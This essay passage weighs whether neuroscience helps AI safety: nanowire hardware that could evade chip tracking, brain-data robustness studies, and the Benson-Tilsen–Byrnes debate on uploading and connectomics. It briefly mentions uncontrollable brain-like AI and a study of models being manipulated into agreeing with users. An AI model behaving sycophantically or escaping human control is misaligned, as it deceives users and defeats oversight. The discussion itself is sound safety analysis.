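Rager and Webster worry that governments might not know about some hardware, such as nanowire networks. To make one, a manufacturer puts a drop of liquid full of microscopic wires on an insulating surface. The wires form a random tangle, so every device has different wiring, and the points where the wires cross act as memristors. Production might not need the clean rooms and precise equipment of an ordinary chip factory. Hobbyists might eventually make such networks from kits, which would complicate attempts to monitor AI by tracking chips. Rager and Webster also expect the unknown wiring to make these networks hard to interpret.

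This worry is distant because existing nanowire networks have mostly short-term memory and perform basic tasks such as recognising simple images. Rager and Webster know of no way to train these networks through their own plasticity alone. In a summary of *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager concludes that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowires than from standard chips, which attract far more investment and are easier to make.

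### Could brain data make AI safer?

Mineault and colleagues are more hopeful about what neuroscience can do for safety. They assess eight proposals, including simulating brains and bodies, training AI on brain recordings, and using neuroscientists' methods to interpret AI systems. Another is to work out the brain's reward functions, which is close to what Byrnes recommends.

The best evidence concerns vision. Mineault and colleagues collect four studies that used brain recordings from mice or macaques to help train or design vision networks. The networks became 9 to 37 percentage points more accurate on distorted or adversarial images. But the studies compared them with networks that had no special protection, not even the standard defence of adding misleading images to the training data (adversarial training).

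To make a fairer comparison, Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which a robust artificial network stood in for the brain. They trained other networks on its answers and then attacked them. Under attack, these networks were 45% accurate with no defence, 62% if they had also learned to match the first network's internal activity, and 68% with adversarial training. Combining matching with adversarial training added at most one more point, which a developer could also get by roughly doubling the computing power. In a second simulation with harder images, the benefit of matching shrank and eventually disappeared as the team added noise to the internal activity, and real brain recordings are also noisy.

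Later evidence is mixed. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) cites several studies in which matching a network to visual cortex made it substantially more robust, but describes the mechanism as poorly understood. Robustness may not require a resemblance to the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine networks made robust by adversarial training and found that their internal activity diverged from that of macaque visual cortex.

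*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) makes a claim closer to AI safety: resemblance to the early visual cortex protects models that handle images and text from being manipulated into agreeing with a user. The comparison covers only 12 models, so another difference between them could explain the result. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that training models to match brain data improved their linguistic competence, which makes them more capable but not necessarily safer.

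In the experiment most relevant to values, described by Mineault and colleagues, researchers tried to improve language models with brain scans of people making moral decisions. The scans had no detectable effect, perhaps because there were too few of them. Researchers can also simply ask people, and speech conveys information faster than current methods can decode it from the brain. In the studies that Mineault and colleagues surveyed, implants decoded speech at up to about 13 bits a second and brain scanners decoded text at about 7, compared with 39 for ordinary speech. Recordings would be worth the expense mainly for things that people can't explain or won't admit, such as how they reach a moral judgement or whether they intend to deceive.

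## In 2026: the dispute over research on copying the brain

Brain data that could make AI safer could also help people build AI that nobody can control. In 2026 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, published an essay arguing that research towards uploading does more harm than good. In the comments, Steven Byrnes accepted the main conclusion but defended connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, as valuable safety research.

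### Why partial success could be worse than failure

Benson-Tilsen objects to what researchers would produce while trying to create uploads, but has little against uploads themselves. A faithful upload would start with human values, and he thinks it could make itself more intelligent and then help people avoid a catastrophe. Bostrom had argued that research on uploading would probably lead to brain-like AI first. Benson-Tilsen adds that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be harmful, and that only nearly complete success would help. He expects most programmes that make progress to end up in the harmful range, because uploading requires many separate abilities and some are much harder than others.

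Benson-Tilsen defines partial brain emulation broadly. An emulation doesn't have to talk, think or learn, and an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron would qualify. Partial emulations in this sense obviously come before uploads, and the fly models may already be examples. But AI companies have had no use for the fly models, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI. He says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far yet. That may be right, but his prediction still has no precedent.

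He is more persuasive about the gaps that researchers fill by training. Suppose a team can measure how neurons fire but not how they change over hours, so it trains an artificial learning rule to produce those changes. The result might behave just like a person for 30 seconds, since nobody learns much in that time. After that, it would learn everything through a rule that no human brain uses, and it would gradually become a capable but alien mind. More training would make it more useful but not much more human, because usefulness is far easier to score than humanity or goodness. An AI company could train the same parts without having an original to match.

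Lappalainen and colleagues' models of the fly's eye support part of this, since some did their task well even though an important cell detected the wrong direction. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) gives a reason to expect drift in people too. Antidepressants and lack of sleep change how people learn and feel, while patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. A slightly wrong learning rule might therefore leave an upload coherent but with a different personality, as if it were permanently on a drug. Scientists have no consensus on how close a copy would have to be to count as "good enough", according to a researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT.

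Complete success might also be worth less than Benson-Tilsen assumes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one upload would need about 20,000 H100 GPUs, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per GPU-hour, running it would cost $40,000 an hour. The upload could run at most about five times faster than a person, far below the 1,000 times Hanson estimated. If human-level AI arrives first, as the post predicts, uploads would come too late and cost too much to help.

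One commenter suggested emulating flies first, then mice, then small primates, arguing that an emulated mouse would never take over the world however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen replied that he worried somebody else might take the mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it. No one knows whether that would produce anything intelligent.

### Sealed projects and copying without understanding

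Benson-Tilsen considers two ways round the problem. In one, a single well-funded project would keep everything secret until it had a finished upload. He finds this implausible because the work would take many years, and knowledge spreads as people change jobs. Outsiders would also gain something just from learning that a method works. Byrnes was similarly doubtful in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He guessed that if uploads did come first, someone would build brain-like AI within a couple of years.

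The other proposal is to copy a brain without learning how it works. A machine that recorded every atom could do this in principle. Benson-Tilsen argues that in practice a team would have to test its models on small pieces of brain and fill the gaps by training. Even a team that avoided this would have invented a way to copy a patch of cortex, which others could enlarge and train.

Byrnes would like it to be possible to copy a brain without understanding it. If an upload ran perfectly but broke whenever anyone altered it, nobody could give it ten times as much cortex and a single drive to raise a company's share price. But he doubts that anyone could make such an upload, and several of his examples show why. In one, cells in a mother's hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses every few minutes while she suckles her young. Researchers seem to have needed decades to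 reproduce those pulses by modelling individual cells, even though they knew exactly what they were trying to explain.

Another example is the cells that help an animal avoid food that made it ill. A new taste sets off chemical changes in these cells that last for three to eight hours. A researcher who assumed that the cells responded only to the last few seconds would be unable to make sense of the data.

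Byrnes was responding to an ambitious uploading plan from the researcher known as davidad. One worry raised in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of the plan, was that researchers might not be able to label enough of the different proteins in cell membranes.

In 2026 Byrnes added a comparison with Pong, the video game from 1972. He says even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the game's circuits transistor by transistor in real time, though a program that follows the game's rules needs hardly any computing power. He concludes that a practical emulation depends on understanding the brain's algorithms. Pong illustrates well how wasteful unnecessary detail can be, but uploaders plan to simulate neurons rather than molecules, and the estimate of 20,000 GPUs suggests this would be expensive rather than impossible. The oxytocin and taste examples are stronger objections,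 because a faster computer wouldn't tell researchers which details their model lacked. Brain circuits also change whenever their owner learns something, as Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* points out, while a game's circuits stay the same.

Some people who want uploads would skip most of the neuroscience. One reader of Byrnes's examples, who had belonged to a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading", proposed recording mice in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors, then training a network to control a simulated mouse in the same way. This is close to what Benson-Tilsen fears, because nearly everything in the network would come from training. Benson-Tilsen considers research based on wiring maps somewhat safer than training a large model on brain recordings.

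### The case for mapping whole brains

Byrnes's defence of connectomics depends on his distinction between the learning and steering subsystems. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argued that neuroscientists should work out human social drives well before they work out the cortex. If the cortex came first, people would have the algorithms for advanced AI but no idea how to give it compassion. He thinks the field is currently working in that order, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning subsystem.

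He expects a whole-brain map to help mostly with the drives. If the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, a laboratory with a small grant can study that method in a small sample, and thousands have done so. The MICrONS map and atlases of gene activity in the mouse cortex are already public. A wiring map also gives only indirect evidence of a learning method.

The steering subsystem, by contrast, is described by Byrnes as a few thousand distinct groups of neurons with particular jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. He says that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Researchers couldn't tell from a map alone which groups produce compassion, but they could use it to choose which ones to test first.

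This is a good argument for studying the steering subsystem, but a weaker one for mapping everything else. It assumes that small samples of cortex are representative, which is one of the points neuroscientists dispute. Brain mappers also hope to do more with their maps. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman expect AI to enable sophisticated simulations of neural circuits.

A project that mapped the hypothalamus and brainstem but left most of the cortex unmapped would avoid some of this risk, though anyone could later use the same microscopes on the cortex. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a whole human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would take 16,000 microscope-years. This assumes expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and faster optics than anyone has yet used for such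 maps. At that rate, the hypothalamus, which is about 4 cubic centimetres, would take about 53 microscope-years (16,000 × 4/1,200). The brainstem would add several times that.

Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They say existing maps of mammalian brains leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality, so AI developers have to design reward functions by trial and error. Both have a stake in brain mapping, since Payne runs E11 Bio, which develops cheaper mapping methods, and Marblestone leads the organisation that launched it. Byrnes, who had some part in the essay, says a White House document on research priorities cited it.

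The map may also come too late. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led work on the fly's map replied that even a mouse map within a decade was somewhat optimistic, and that advanced AI would arrive well before uploading. By 2026 Byrnes was talking about a basic human map in 2040, or 2050 with less money, and he takes the long wait as a reason to start now.

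### How much delay is worth

Both men want to delay advanced AI for as long as possible and to solve alignment. Byrnes suggested that their real disagreement was over how much of one goal to give up for the other, and Benson-Tilsen thought this might be right. Benson-Tilsen believes people are safer while nobody understands the brain's algorithms, and he opposes any research that would noticeably change that. He also thinks advanced AI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably. Byrnes puts the chance that it will take that long at somewhat under half, and he doubts that anyone could police researchers who try out small models and publish what they find.

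As a rough example, Benson-Tilsen said he would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years to raise the chance of solving alignment within ten years by 0.1 percentage points. Refusing makes sense if each year of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.05 points, which seems a low threshold.

But would research on copying the brain cost anything like two years? *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* credits neuroscience with 3% of AI progress and estimates that $100 million of emulation research would be 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. The money would then bring advanced AI forward by

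0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

Two years is about 900 times as long, so two people could agree on the value of delay and still disagree completely about the research. The estimate is very rough, and an AI model wrote most of the appendix it comes from. The estimate also treats all relevant neuroscience as equally useful to AI companies, whereas Benson-Tilsen thinks research aimed at copying intelligence is unusually dangerous. Still, he gives little reason to expect a loss of years rather than days or weeks. Holding the research back also has drawbacks. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that neuroscience and brain imaging have many other uses, most of them good.

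The two also disagree about how much to trust claims that a project will help safety more than it speeds up AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks people have often made this claim, funders have believed it, and the main result has been faster AI. He compares choosing among such projects to shopping at a used-car lot, where there is probably a good car somewhere but a buyer who can't identify it should go elsewhere. He applies the same standard to himself, and now thinks he and his co-authors probably shouldn't have published their paper on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty.

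Byrnes agrees that this history justifies suspicion, but he thinks each argument must still be judged on its merits. He says some researchers rushed to publish ideas because alignment required them, without noticing that advanced AI required them too and that somebody would therefore have published them eventually. He argues that reward functions are different because developers can build a powerful AI without knowing how to make it kind, so nobody may ever do that work unless safety researchers do.

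Benson-Tilsen answered that work this safe probably avoids the hard part, which is understanding whether a mind will keep its values as it learns and modifies itself. Byrnes thought this was asking too much, since nobody demands such an understanding before handing the world to the next generation. Benson-Tilsen replied that a machine with a few copied drives would not be human, as the next generation will be. He is right, but that is a reason to study human drives more thoroughly rather than leave them alone. They eventually agreed to set the question aside.

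### What experiments could settle

Several of the factual claims could be tested, mostly in animals:

| Claim | Possible test | Result that favours holding back | Result that favours going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of cortex would help AI companies | Train networks with MICrONS wiring and with shuffled wiring on new tasks | The real wiring learns from much less data | No difference |
| Training adds ability faster than likeness | Fill gaps in a model of a small animal by training, then compare it with the animal over seconds, minutes and hours | Its task scores rise while its behaviour drifts | Scores and likeness rise together |
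| Maps speed up research on drives | Use a map of a mouse's hypothalamus to choose cells that might control a social behaviour, then activate them | The choices are no better than those made without a map | They are right much more often |

If the first test showed that the real wiring learns faster, researchers would have made the discovery that Benson-Tilsen wants to prevent, and publishing it would show every AI company where to look. The hypothalamus test carries much less of that risk, and it would check whether connectomics has the main benefit that Byrnes claims for it. Researchers could run it long before anyone could map a human brain.
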